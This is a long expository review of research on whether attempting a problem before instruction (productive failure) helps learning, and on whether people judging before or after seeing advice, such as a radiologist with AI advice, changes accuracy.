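They tested this with psychology students, who looked for patterns in simplified data from classic memory experiments and drew graphs. One data set showed what people remembered about a visit to the doctor. The students then read a chapter or heard a lecture about what the patterns meant. About a week later, they had to predict the results of a new experiment.

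In one version, 18 graduate students analysed the data on one topic and then read a chapter about it. For a second topic, they read the chapter and wrote a two-to-three-page summary. They picked out about three of the four key ideas for each topic and reported spending similar amounts of time on both. But when they made predictions, they used more ideas from the topic whose data they had analysed.

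When students had overlooked an idea in the data, they still used it in their predictions 44% of the time, compared with 11% for ideas they had left out of their summaries. Analysing the data seems to have helped them understand even the ideas in the chapter that they had not spotted themselves.

This differs from the generation effect, which concerns memory for what a person produced. In an earlier experiment, students who had only read about the data scored almost perfectly when checking general statements about the concepts, but fell behind when using the concepts to make predictions. The explanation also mattered, because students who analysed the data twice without hearing the lecture did worse than students who analysed it and then heard the lecture.

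Schwartz and Martin applied the approach to statistics in 2004. They found that students who invented their own formula for variance, a measure of how spread out a set of numbers is, were better at applying what they had learned to new problems. Kapur introduced productive failure in 2008. He chose problems that students would probably fail to solve, whereas Schwartz and Bransford had chosen examples that made important patterns easier to see. *Designing for Productive Failure in Mathematical Problem Solving* (Kapur and Lee, 2009) reported two classroom studies of productive failure in Singapore.

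### The three strikers

In the best-known productive-failure problem, students see how many goals three football strikers scored in each of 20 seasons and have to invent a formula that shows which player is the most consistent. They have not yet learned about standard deviation, which would answer the question.

Kapur and Roll print the full list of goals, from which anyone can work out how different measures would rate the players.

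| Measure | Mike Arwen | Dave Backhand | Ivan Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average goals per season | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Best season minus worst season | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average change from one season to the next | 4.4 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Standard deviation | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

Students usually begin with what they know, such as averages, graphs and differences between numbers. Averages don't help, because all three players average 14, and neither does the gap between the best and worst seasons. Students can see for themselves that these ideas fail. A graph shows Ivan jumping between about 10 and 18 goals while Dave mostly stays near 14, so a formula that rates them equally must be missing something.

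Comparing each season with the one before works better but has its own problems. If a group counts rises as positive and falls as negative, they cancel out. Mike scored 14 goals in both his first season and his last, so his changes add up to zero, as if he had scored 14 every year. Ignoring the signs gives the 4.4 in the table, but that figure depends on the order of the seasons. If Mike had scored the same totals from lowest to highest, his average change would have been about 0.5.

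After the attempts, the teacher compares the groups' solutions and then works through the standard method. The teacher can use the failures to explain each part of the formula. Measuring every season from the average, instead of from the season before, means the order no longer matters. Squaring the distances stops the positive and negative ones from cancelling out. Dividing by the number of seasons makes it fair to compare a veteran with a newcomer.

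For Dave, the squared distances from 14 add up to 114. Dividing by 20 gives 5.7, and the square root of that is about 2.4. He is the most consistent of the three, just ahead of Mike.

### Kapur's experiments

*Productive failure in learning the concept of variance* (Kapur, 2012) compared this lesson with ordinary teaching. The 133 students were ninth-graders at a public school in Singapore, where students normally learn standard deviation a year later. Each class had four 50-minute periods with the same teacher. *Learning from Productive Failure* (Kapur, 2015) describes what happened in each one.

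| Period | Problem first | Teaching first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Groups of three try the striker problem without help | The teacher explains variance with worked examples, and students solve similar problems |
| 2 | The groups continue | Students solve three more problems, and the teacher discusses them |
| 3 | The teacher compares the groups' attempts and explains standard deviation | Groups of three solve the striker problem, and the teacher discusses it |
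| 4 | Students solve three practice problems, and the teacher discusses them | The same three practice problems and discussion |

The groups that tried first produced about six solutions each. None of the groups found the standard deviation or any other formula that worked reliably. The students who were taught first just used the formula.

On a test the next day, the students who had tried first did better on conceptual understanding and transfer. They were as good as the others at calculating and interpreting a standard deviation, even though they had spent half their lesson time without seeing the correct method.

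Part of the advantage may come from the choice of questions. On some conceptual questions, students had to find what was missing from a faulty measure and correct it. The problem-first classes had just practised something similar when they spent a period looking at faulty measures. That practice can't easily explain why they also did better on normalization, which neither group had studied.

Another concern is that Kapur compared whole classes, which may have differed before the lessons began. In an experiment published in 2014, Kapur dealt with this by randomly assigning ninth-graders to try the problem before or after the teaching. Again, those who tried first learned more. Other researchers found similar benefits in randomised experiments. They include Schwartz and colleagues, who studied eighth-graders learning about density, and DeCaro and Rittle-Johnson, who studied younger children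 learning about simple equations.

In the 2012 study, students who produced more solutions scored higher on every part of the test. Kapur takes this as evidence that producing solutions helps students learn, but students who are better at maths might simply do both. Kapur and Bielaczyc looked into this with 302 students at three schools with very different maths results. The students differed less in how many solutions they could produce than in their maths ability, and trying first helped at all three schools. That makes ability a less likely explanation, though keener students may still have produced more solutions and paid more attention to the lesson.

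### Why would a failed attempt help?

Researchers usually describe a chain of four steps that begins with prior knowledge. To measure consistency, students have to think about averages, graphs and differences, so they have these in mind when the teacher introduces the new formula. The same idea best explained why a wrong guess about "whale" helps people remember "mammal".

If this is how it works, an attempt could help even when it is far from correct, and some evidence supports this. Loibl and Rummel gave some students hints during their attempts, such as a case where their solution wouldn't work. The hints led to better solutions but did not improve scores on the later test. In a study by Kapur, seventh-graders who got hints learned less than those who worked without help. But Kapur taught only one class with each method, so the difference may have come from the classes themselves.

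Next, students notice a gap in their knowledge. Those who can see that Ivan is erratic, but can't write a formula to measure it, know what they need from the lesson. Kapur tested this indirectly by having some students attempt the problem themselves while others evaluated their peers' failed attempts. Both groups then had the same kind of lesson. Students who had made their own attempts reported more mental effort and more interest in knowing the correct solution. They also did better on conceptual understanding and transfer, after Kapur adjusted for differences in ability and prior knowledge.

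So the benefit doesn't seem to come just from seeing wrong answers. But how well watching works may depend on what students already know. In *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction* (2021), students who watched someone else's failed attempt learned more from the lesson if they already knew more, while prior knowledge made no difference for students who made their own attempt.

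Students also have to see which features of the problem matter. The three strikers have the same average and the same best and worst seasons, which leads students to look at how the goals are spread out in between. The 44% and 11% in Schwartz and Bransford's experiment are the best evidence for this step. The step depends heavily on the choice of examples, and a radiologist who enters "yes" or "no" beside a single X-ray has no similar X-rays to compare it with.

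Finally, the teacher explains why the attempts fall short. Because the students have already tried to compare players, they know what problem dividing by the number of seasons solves. If they had been given the formula first, they might have been told to divide before they had any reason to wonder why. Sinha and Kapur describe experiments by Loibl and Leuders in which teachers prompted students to think through their own errors during the lesson. These students understood the concept better than students who had to make the connection themselves.

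It is hard to tell how much each step contributes because most experiments change the order of the whole lesson, which affects all four steps at once.

### The pooled results

Sinha and Kapur combined 53 studies from 45 articles, with more than 12,000 participants. Trying first improved conceptual knowledge and transfer by an average of g = 0.36, with a plausible range from 0.20 to 0.51. This means the average student who tried first did better than about 64% of the students who were taught first. For procedures, the average difference was close to zero (−0.03). But some groups, such as younger children, did slightly better when they were taught first.

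Kapur and Roll therefore advise teachers to save productive failure for three to five big ideas a semester. They don't claim it helps students practise calculations. A radiologist who has already judged thousands of heart scans is closer to practising a skill than to learning a new concept.

Many of the 53 studies put a problem before the lesson without following the rest of Kapur's design. Sinha and Kapur checked each comparison against seven criteria:

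1. The problem allows several kinds of solution (93% of comparisons).
2. The article gives evidence that students produced several solutions (60%).
3. The problem is designed to draw students in, for example with a story (61%).
4. Students work in groups (53%).
5. The teaching builds on the students' own solutions (45%).
6. During the attempt, the teacher encourages students to keep trying and makes clear that they don't have to find the right answer.
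7. The teaching is a discussion instead of a lecture (34%).

The benefit was larger when a lesson met any of these criteria, and it ranged from 0.37 to 0.58 in lessons that followed the design closely. The differences were clearest for producing several solutions, working in groups, building on students' solutions and holding a discussion. Producing several solutions, working in groups and holding a discussion together explained about 14% of the variation in results, so most of the variation had other causes.

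Most interfaces that ask people to judge before seeing AI advice would meet few of these criteria. A yes-or-no box takes one answer from one person, and the AI usually gives the same recommendation whatever that person enters.

### How far can we trust the average?

Sinha and Kapur searched for articles that cited at least one of five papers on productive failure by Kapur and colleagues. A critic testing the idea would probably cite one of them too, so the search should have caught some unfavourable results. But it could easily have missed studies that compared the same two orders of teaching under another name.

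Of the 166 comparisons, 85 were quasi-experimental. In these, researchers compared whole classes without assigning students at random, and the classes often differed in more than whether the problem or the teaching came first. For example, they might have had different teachers, or only one class might have had prompts. The other 81 were true experiments, which changed only the order. The benefit tended to be smaller in these, although that difference could be due to chance.

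This also makes it harder to interpret the results for the seven criteria. On average, the quasi-experimental lessons met 77% of the criteria and the experimental ones met 32%, so the lessons that followed Kapur's design most closely were mostly in the less controlled studies. Their larger benefit may come from the design, from looser comparisons, or from both. Sinha and Kapur found no sign that the criteria predicted results differently in the two kinds of study, but looser comparisons could still have inflated the benefit.

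Another problem is that the second criterion depends on what researchers chose to report. Teams whose students produced many solutions had more reason to count and report them. Few teams reported how many students failed, so the meta-analysis can't show whether failure itself matters.

Kapur developed the method under review and promotes it. Kapur and Roll say they have worked with hundreds of teachers and schools, and they describe 0.58 as about three times a good teacher's effect in a year. That comparison is too generous, because a test on a single concept soon after the lesson will usually show a larger effect than an exam covering a year's work. Sinha and Kapur sorted the studies into those that took a few hours and those that took a few days, including the tests, so we can learn little from their average about what students still understand months later.

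About three quarters of the comparisons were in maths and physics, and many of those covered the same few topics, such as variance. Sinha and Kapur say there are still too few studies of professionals to know whether the method helps them.

They also tested for publication bias and found no clear sign that small studies with disappointing results were missing. Most of the statistically significant results had p-values well below the usual cut-off of 0.05, as one would expect if the effect were real.

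Sinha and Kapur used that second test to estimate a true effect of 0.87, more than twice the average of 0.36 they had found. This is strange, because correcting for missing studies with disappointing results should lower the average. The method uses only significant results, and when the benefit varies between studies, those tend to come from the studies where it was largest. The test is good evidence that trying first can help, but 0.36 is a much better estimate of how much it helps.

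## When does attempting a problem first fail to help?

Attempting a problem first is least likely to help young children or students who are learning to carry out a procedure. It also seems to fail when students don't notice that their attempt was wrong. In some experiments, students who tried first did worse than students who had the lesson first, as one prominent theory predicts for beginners.

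### The case for showing beginners the solution

Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller and others have developed since the 1980s, starts from the limits of working memory, where people hold what they are currently thinking about. Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2019), in *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction*, put the limit at four or fewer new items when a person has to process them together. Knowledge already stored in long-term memory doesn't count towards this limit.

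Ashman and colleagues use the term "element interactivity" for the number of things a learner has to consider at once. In their example, learning the names of the animals in a forest may take a long time, but a student can learn each name separately. Working out what happens to the hawks when the slugs decline is harder, because the student has to keep in mind that thrushes eat slugs, that hawks eat thrushes, and how a change in one affects the next. Element interactivity depends on the learner as well as the problem, since someone who knows the food chain well can answer without working through it.

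According to the theory, a beginner who attempts a complex problem overloads working memory and then takes in little of the lesson. A worked example shows each step of the solution, so beginners can concentrate on understanding it. This advantage shrinks and can reverse for advanced learners, because the example repeats what they know and matching it to their own knowledge takes effort. Under this theory, beginners should start with the lesson and, as they gain expertise, eventually start with the problem. Supporters of productive failure expect trying first to help both groups.

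Many experiments have found that beginners learn more from worked examples than from solving problems. Kapur replies that much of this evidence compares worked examples with unguided problem solving and leaves out the teaching phase. The choice of comparison mattered in an experiment that Van Harsel, Hoogerheide and colleagues reported in *Effects of Different Sequences of Examples and Problems on Motivation and Learning* (2019). Students who only studied examples did better on a test than students who only solved problems. But when students alternated between the two, it made no difference which came first.

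Ashman and colleagues criticize one of Kapur's 2014 experiments because the students who had the lesson first then had to spend a long time solving a single problem in several ways, even though they already knew the correct method. Few teachers would plan a lesson like that, so some of the apparent benefit of trying first may come from comparing it with an awkward alternative.

### Which light bulb saves the most energy?

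Ashman and colleagues ran two experiments in which they changed only whether the lesson or the problems came first. Students about ten years old at a school in Victoria, Australia, had to work out which of several light bulbs saved the most energy.

In one problem, bulb A used 30 joules of electrical energy per second and gave out 15 as light. Bulb B used 20 and gave out 12, and bulb C used 30 and gave out 12. Many children choose A, which gives out the most light. The right answer is B, because it turns 60% of its energy into light, compared with 50% for A. The researchers counted eight interacting elements in this calculation, well above the limit of four.

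All 64 children in the first experiment had the same 25-minute lesson together, which included an explanation of the common mistake. Half of them, chosen at random, worked on problems for 15 minutes before the lesson and read about an unrelated topic afterwards. The others did the reading first and the problems last. In the second experiment, 71 different children were given the heat from each bulb instead of the light. They had to subtract to find the light, which raised the number of elements to twelve.

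| Average score | Problem first | Lesson first |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, similar problems | 50% | 71% |
| Experiment 1, transfer problems | 30% | 41% |
| Experiment 2, similar problems | 45% | 65% |
| Experiment 2, transfer problems | 38% | 56% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one on transfer problems in the first experiment. This is good evidence that these children learned more when the lesson came first, but much weaker evidence that complexity was the reason, because neither experiment included simple material. The advantage on similar problems was also almost the same with eight elements (d = 0.56) as with twelve (d = 0.57).

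The children were mainly learning a calculation, and Sinha and Kapur's meta-analysis found no benefit of trying first for learning procedures. But it didn't find a disadvantage this large either, and supporters of productive failure would not have expected the children who tried first to do worse on transfer.

Their age may be part of the explanation. Tech & Learning's *Study*, an article on the meta-analysis, reports that second and fifth graders did not get the advantage that older students did. Mazziotti and colleagues (2019) wondered whether earlier experiments with young children had failed because they left out important parts of Kapur's design. They taught 228 German fifth-graders about equivalent fractions, using a problem about sharing pizzas fairly between boys and girls. This time the lesson compared typical wrong solutions with the correct one, and some children worked in pairs.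 Trying first still gave no advantage, and neither did working in pairs.

Mazziotti and colleagues suggest that children of this age may find it harder to keep track of the steps in a problem, or to keep going when they get stuck. This is hard to test directly because researchers can't give both age groups the same task. A problem that teenagers can attempt but not solve is usually impossible for a ten-year-old.

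### An unexpected reversal

The two theories disagree most clearly about beginners, so the obvious test is to give the same lesson to students who know different amounts. He, Fiorella and Lemons (2025) did this in *Does Instruction-First or Problem-Solving-First Depend on Learners' Prior Knowledge?*, with 367 students in an introductory biology course and 138 in a more advanced biochemistry course at an American university. They randomly assigned students in each course to try the problem before or after the lesson.

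The topic was noncovalent interactions, the attractions between charged parts of molecules that help hold a protein in shape. Students had 25 minutes to predict how two mutations would change one of these attractions in a protein and explain why. The lesson was a 26-minute set of videos that compared correct reasoning with common mistakes, and students watched it outside class. On the final test, the near-transfer problems were about mutations in other proteins. For far transfer, students had to choose which of three amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) would interact with part of a drug.

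| | Introductory biology | Biochemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Typical score on a test of prior knowledge (out of 22) | 12 | 16 |
| Better order according to productive failure | Problem first | Problem first |
| Better order according to cognitive load theory | Lesson first | Problem first, if students know enough |
| Near transfer, problem first (out of 24) | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| Near transfer, lesson first | 5.1 | 10.7 |
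| Far transfer, problem first | 8.0 | 11.3 |
| Far transfer, lesson first | 6.4 | 12.7 |

The introductory students did better on near transfer when they tried first, while the biochemistry students did better when they had the lesson first. The differences were small, a little over one point out of 24.

He and colleagues report no significant difference on far transfer in either course. But for the biochemistry students, they give a p-value of 0.44 with F = 4.14, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04. If the F statistic is right, having the lesson first helped these students on far transfer too.

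Supporters of productive failure would have expected the first result but not the second. Cognitive load theory can explain the second, because the biochemistry students got less than half the marks and were arguably still beginners at this kind of problem. But the introductory students knew even less, so by that reasoning they should have needed the lesson first even more than the biochemistry students did.

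He and colleagues suggest that the biochemistry students had met these ideas in earlier courses and assumed they could solve the problem. They may have relied on shortcuts without noticing what they didn't understand. Scores on the short quizzes built into the videos fit this idea. Biochemistry students who had tried the problem first scored lower than those who hadn't, as if the attempt had made them learn less from the lesson. Introductory students who had tried first scored higher than those who hadn't.

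He and colleagues call this explanation speculative, and the courses differed in other ways. In the introductory course, for example, the students who tried first had an extra day to watch the videos because the lesson fell on a weekend, although they didn't play them more often. Within each course, the effect of the order didn't depend on how much students already knew. This is only weak evidence against prior knowledge as the cause, because students on the same course had fairly similar scores.

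### Students who don't know they have failed

Most successful experiments on productive failure have been in maths and science. Nachtigall, Serova and Rummel (2020), in *When failure fails to be productive*, tried to repeat the result with students learning social science research methods. They followed Kapur's design closely, with group work, a problem students could attempt but not fully solve, and a lesson based on typical mistakes.

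In the first study, 212 German tenth-graders learned how to design an experiment. Small groups planned a study to test teachers' suggestions for improving maths lessons, such as having students work together. The groups that tried this before the lesson came up with about four ideas each. Almost two thirds of the ideas had no control group, and 93% had no initial test of what students already knew. The lesson explained why a study needs both.

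The students who tried first scored 11.0 out of 25 on the final test, and those who had the lesson first scored 13.9. In a second study, 152 students learned why a correlation doesn't prove that one thing causes another. The two groups' scores were almost the same, at 9.6 and 10.1 out of 21. Nachtigall and colleagues assigned whole classes to each order, so differences between the classes could have affected both results. But the students' school grades were similar, and neither study showed any sign that trying first helped.

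The attempts seem to have made the students overconfident. In the first study, students who had just tried the problem rated their competence at 3.5 out of 5, while students who had just had the lesson rated theirs at 3.1. After the lesson, the first group's rating fell to 3.0, and the students whose confidence fell furthest tended to do worst on the test. In the second study, 93% of the groups that tried first wrongly concluded that a correlational study could show cause and effect. They too felt more competent at that point than the students who had just had the lesson.

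This could explain why the striker problem works better, since students can see from a graph that some of their formulas are wrong. A plan for an experiment, by contrast, looks complete even without a control group. A radiologist who wrongly enters "no" also sees no sign of her mistake in the X-ray, at least until she sees the AI's answer.

Loibl and Leuders (2025), in *Can failure be made productive also in Bayesian reasoning?*, found a similar problem within maths. Bayesian reasoning means revising a probability in light of new evidence, such as the chance that a patient has a disease after a positive test. Loibl had earlier found that trying first helped students learn about variance, especially if the lesson built on typical student solutions. In the new experiment, neither trying first nor building on student solutions made a difference. Loibl and Leuders think the students recalled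 what they knew about probability without exploring the problem or noticing what they were missing. The mistakes discussed in the lesson also didn't match the ones the students had made.

*Knowing what you don't know makes failure productive*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists this as the only recorded attempt to replicate Loibl's earlier study and marks it as failed. But the attempt included only 75 students. An experiment of that size has roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a benefit as large as the average in Sinha and Kapur's meta-analysis, so the new result is weak evidence by itself.

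Before running their own studies, Nachtigall and colleagues found eight experiments on subjects outside maths and science or on general skills such as designing a fair test. Trying first helped in only two of them, both by Schwartz and Bransford. In one of the others, 84 college students diagnosed and treated virtual dental patients either before or after a lecture, and the order made no difference. Most of the eight left out the comparison between students' mistakes and the correct solution, so they did not fully test Kapur's method.

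### Do students have to make the attempt themselves?

If an attempt helps by preparing students for the lesson, something else might prepare them just as well. Kapur found that students learned more from making their own attempts than from evaluating other students' failed ones. In *Do examples of failure effectively prepare students for learning from subsequent instruction?*, Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel (2020) argued that the students who evaluated attempts may have been at a disadvantage because they saw only the finished work, not how the other students arrived at it.

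In a later experiment, *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction*, the same researchers had some students try to solve a problem before a lesson, while others looked at another student's failed solutions or watched the whole process of another student trying and failing. Students who made their own attempt did no better than those who looked at the failed solutions, and worse than those who watched the whole process. The researchers compared these groups only with each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of them would have beaten students who had the lesson first.

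In Kapur (2017), students made up their own maths problems about an unfamiliar situation, and a randomly chosen half also tried to solve them. After a lesson on a new concept, that half understood it better. So making up problems and trying to solve them seems to help more than only making them up. The results are compatible if the benefit comes from thinking through possible solutions, which students can also do while watching someone else struggle.

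Students may not need to see a failure at all. In 2015, Glogger-Frey and colleagues asked 42 student teachers to prepare for a lesson on judging learning strategies. Some invented their own criteria, and others studied a worked solution to the same problem. Those who studied the solution learned more, even though those who invented criteria were more curious and more aware of gaps in their knowledge. Curiosity and awareness of gaps are two of the main reasons researchers give for why trying first should help.

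Two years later, Glogger-Frey and colleagues got the opposite result in a lesson on density and ratios, where students also had extra practice. Sweller argues that the practice made the material less demanding, so students had the capacity to work things out for themselves. His explanation fits cognitive load theory, but he proposed it after seeing the results.

### Conditions for a benefit

The clearest factor is the type of knowledge, since trying first helps more with new ideas than with procedures. Ashman and colleagues think this difference may be due to complexity. Some tests of conceptual knowledge cover something quite simple, such as what the equals sign means, while a procedure often has several connected steps. If they are right, trying first should help less with more complex concepts. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2021 with introductory chemistry students and found that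 trying first made no difference to conceptual knowledge, whether the material was simple or complex.

The problem's difficulty also matters, but the best level is hard to specify in advance. The problem in Nachtigall and colleagues' first study was as hard as Kapur recommends, and trying it first still didn't help, perhaps because students had no way to test their ideas. Whether people can tell that their own answer is wrong may matter as much as how hard the problem is.

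The evidence on prior knowledge is contradictory. He and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and Sweller, with only 47 participants, in which beginners in middle-school physics did better when the lesson came first. He and colleagues also describe a large study of an introductory biology course in which trying first helped students at every level of achievement and helped the weakest most. Given these results and the reversal between the biology and biochemistry students, we can't simply say that beginners need one order and advanced students the other. None of these students had experience comparable to a radiologist's.

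Finally, the attempt needs a good lesson after it. In the meta-analysis, the benefit was larger when teachers built on students' own solutions. Mazziotti's and Nachtigall's teams both used lessons that discussed typical mistakes, but their students still gained nothing from trying first. The mistakes came from earlier students, which kept the teaching the same for everyone but meant the teacher wasn't responding to what each group had just done.

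## How does an earlier judgment change the way people take advice?

People who have already given an answer usually move only part of the way towards an adviser's, even when the adviser knows as much as they do. But those who see the advice first often can't tell how much it has influenced them. The order seems to matter most when the advice is far from what most people would say, and in that case judging first is safer.

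### Judges and advisers

Psychologists study this by making one person the "judge", who has to decide, and another the "adviser", whose opinion the judge can use or ignore. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) used this arrangement to test the timing of advice. The questions came from recent business news and had two options, such as whether Americans spent 41% of their food money in supermarkets or in restaurants. Judges chose an answer and said how likely it was to be right, from 50% to 100%.

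Some judges answered, saw the advice and then answered again. Others saw the advice before giving any answer. A third group saw only the advisers' answers, without the question.

Joaquin (2023) reviews this experiment in *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice* and reports the results for cases where the advisers agreed. Final answers matched the advice 86.5% of the time when judges answered first and 88% when they saw the advice first, a difference that could be due to chance. The judges who answered first were the most accurate, followed by those who saw the advice first, then those who never saw the question. Sniezek and Buckley think answering first made judges process more information.

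The advisers were ordinary participants, randomly assigned to advise rather than judge, so the judges had little to gain from copying them. Joaquin points out that with expert advisers, the judges who saw the advice first might have done better.

The matching figures also include judges who would have chosen the same answer without the advice. Numerical estimates allow a finer measure.

### How much weight do people give advice?

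The weight of advice is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge first estimates 100, the adviser says 160, and the judge settles on 120. She has moved 20 of the 60 units between them:

(120 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 20/60 = 1/3

A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, 1 means that she adopted it, and 0.5 means that she split the difference.

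An average weight can hide very different behaviour. Someone who ignores two pieces of advice and fully adopts a third has an average weight of one third, the same as someone who moves a third of the way towards each. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) therefore treats the three responses in its title as separate choices. The formula also needs a first estimate, so researchers can't normally use it for people who saw the advice first.

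In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people gave advice less weight than their own opinions. According to Joaquin, the participants gave their own estimates about 70% to 80% of the weight.

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) shows the downside of this. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again with their own estimate and one from another student, and gave a final answer. They earned a small bonus for each answer that was more accurate than average.

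The students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 gave it less than 0.5. Yaniv used the correct dates to work out the best weight for each answer, which averaged 0.44. Even the small weight the students gave the advice reduced their average error from 56 years to 45. Raising every weight by 0.17, the average shortfall, would have improved accuracy by only a few per cent more.

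The half of the students with more accurate first estimates gave advice a weight of 0.20, and the other half gave it 0.33. In a second study, Yaniv chose advice that was near each person's estimate, far from it or in between.

| Weight of advice | Near | In between | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate half | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Less accurate half | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

People who knew more gave advice less weight the further it was from their own view. If a radiologist does the same, she will give the AI's advice the least weight when it differs most from her own judgment. This protects her from the AI's large mistakes, but it also makes her less likely to correct large mistakes of her own.

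In a third study, Yaniv created the advice by adding years to each person's estimate or subtracting them, so that half of it pointed towards the truth and half away from it. People gave more weight to the advice that pointed towards the truth. When the advice was far from their own estimate, the more knowledgeable half of participants gave it a weight of 0.27 if it pointed towards the truth and 0.18 if it pointed away. So people could to some extent tell good advice from bad without being told which was which. But everyone in these studies judged before seeing advice, so we can't tell from them whether judging first helped.

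### Why do people hold on to their own answer?

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. A radiologist can recall what she saw in the X-ray that made her enter "no", while the 72% may come with no reasons. This would also explain why people who know more take less advice, since they can think of more reasons for their own answer.

Another possibility is that people become attached to an answer once they have committed to it. Yaniv doubts this, because his participants answered in private, could earn money for accuracy and didn't have to justify themselves. That makes embarrassment an unlikely explanation, but people may dislike changing their minds even in private. Yaniv also had no comparison group that skipped recording a first answer.

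*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* offers a more sympathetic explanation for why participants don't take more advice in these experiments, even though they would earn more if they did. They may be bringing a sensible caution from outside the laboratory, where trusting others too much can have very bad results.

Experiments on estimating the calories in foods help separate the effect of recording an answer from the effect of having one in mind. Joaquin describes three by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel. In the first, some people made their own estimate before seeing other people's. Others saw those estimates without knowing what the food was, which stopped them from forming an opinion. This second group stayed closer to the advice and was more accurate, though less confident. In the other two experiments, the comparison group knew the food but did not record a first estimate, and was still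 less accurate than the people who didn't know the food.

In related experiments, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that people weighed opinions more equally, and were more accurate, when they took another person's perspective. The pattern was similar when people had not recorded a first estimate. Forming an opinion therefore seems to be enough to make people favour it. Recording it may make them favour it more, but a radiologist who sees the advice first can still form a view of the X-ray within seconds and hold on to it.

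Keeping people from forming an opinion first helped them estimate calories but did not help them answer Sniezek and Buckley's business questions. This is probably because the people estimating calories had several estimates to combine, while judges who saw only the advisers' shared answer could do little except copy it. Neither experiment provides a practical rule for a radiologist, who has to look at the image.

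### What happens when people see the advice first?

Anchoring can give early advice too much influence. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, describe it as adjusting too little from a value one has already considered, and argue that people do this partly to avoid extreme adjustments. In six of their seven studies, people were less likely to adjust by more than a given amount when that amount was closer to the maximum allowed, even though the maximum was plainly irrelevant to the answer.

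A person's own first estimate can also be an anchor, so whether they make a judgment before or after seeing advice partly determines which number they start from.

Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, tested whether people notice the influence of early advice. They asked students at the University of Waterloo in Canada to estimate the years of 100 historical events, such as the start of the Ming dynasty. In their third experiment, 44 students gave their own estimate, saw another student's and then gave a final one. Another 44 saw the other student's estimate first, said what they would have guessed without it, and then gave a final estimate that could take it into account.

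| Median distance from the adviser's estimate | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| "Own" estimate | 55 years | 20 years |
| Final estimate | 21 years | 12 years |

The students who saw the advice first couldn't ignore it when making their supposedly independent estimates, which were much closer to the advice than the other group's. Yet when they combined their own estimate with the advice, they gave their own slightly more weight than the other group did (0.68 against 0.62, a difference that could be chance). They may have thought they were relying mainly on their own judgment when the advice had already changed it.

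Students who saw the adviser's estimates before making their own trusted the adviser more. When asked how likely it was that the true year of an event fell within a certain range around the adviser's estimate, they said 54% on average, compared with 49% for students who judged first. The true year was in that range for only 15 of the 100 events. Koehler and Beauregard call the extra confidence an "illusion of confirmation", because people treat a guess that the advice has influenced as separate evidence for the advice.

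It is strange to ask people what they would have guessed without advice they have just seen, and the question may change how they use that advice. But Koehler and Beauregard also found the extra confidence in two earlier experiments that didn't include the question.

Telling people to ignore the advice may not solve the problem. Koehler and Beauregard describe a study by Kelley and Lindsay in which participants saw a list of answers that the researchers said were wrong. The participants still gave those answers more often, and with more confidence, than they would have without the list. A radiologist who tries to ignore the 72% until she has made up her mind could have the same difficulty.

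Koehler and Beauregard suggest that this influence could offset people's usual tendency to give advice too little weight. Whether that improves accuracy depends on how good the advice is.

### Does early advice always pull people towards it?

*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) found that people who saw typical advice before judging made fewer estimates close to it than people who judged first.

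*Some Advice on Advice*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a survey in which 605 people guessed a person's age from a photograph and could win a small bonus for guessing within three years. Half got advice before they saw the photograph, and half guessed before getting the advice and could then revise their guess. The advice was the median guess of a separate group, though participants thought it came from one other person.

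Suppose people guess a man's age from a photograph, and most guesses fall between 35 and 45, with a median of 40. Someone who hears an adviser say "40" before guessing may ask herself whether he looks older or younger than that, then settle on 38 or 42, away from the advice. Someone who has already guessed 40 sees that the adviser agrees and stays there, while someone who guessed 43 may move a little closer to 40.

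Now suppose the advice is 60. Nearly everyone who sees it first will think the man looks younger, but they may stop adjusting at 48. Someone who first guessed 42 may move only to 45. Rader and colleagues also found that when the advice was unusually high or low, people who saw it first ended up closer to it than people who judged first.

People who saw typical advice first were less confident in it, which helped to explain why they moved away from it. When they talked through their reasoning, they were also more likely to criticise the advice and look for further clues. Koehler and Beauregard found the opposite. A photograph gives people plenty of evidence of their own, while many students probably had little idea when the Ming dynasty began, so they had little reason to move away from the adviser's year.

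In another of Rader and colleagues' studies, with 1,232 participants, advice improved accuracy whether people saw it before or after making their own judgment. Judging first was better when the advice was extreme. For typical advice, the Association for Psychological Science reports that judging first was also better, while Joaquin describes the two orders as about equally accurate. The case for judging first is therefore clearest when the advice is badly wrong.

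These estimates were on a scale, so people could adjust them by a year or two in either direction. A radiologist could similarly adjust an AI's estimate from 72% to 65%, but she can only agree or disagree with a yes-or-no finding.

### Why are independent errors useful?

If two people make different mistakes, combining their judgments can cancel some of the error. Suppose the true value is 100 and each person is always wrong by 20, equally often too high and too low. If their errors are independent, there are four equally likely results:

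| First estimate | Second estimate | Average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| 80 | 120 | 100 | 0 |
| 120 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| 120 | 120 | 120 | 20 |

The average of the two estimates is off by 20 half the time and exactly right the other half, so its mean error is 10. That is half the error of either person alone, even though neither knows more than the other. If the second person copies the first, the second opinion adds nothing, because the average is always off by 20.

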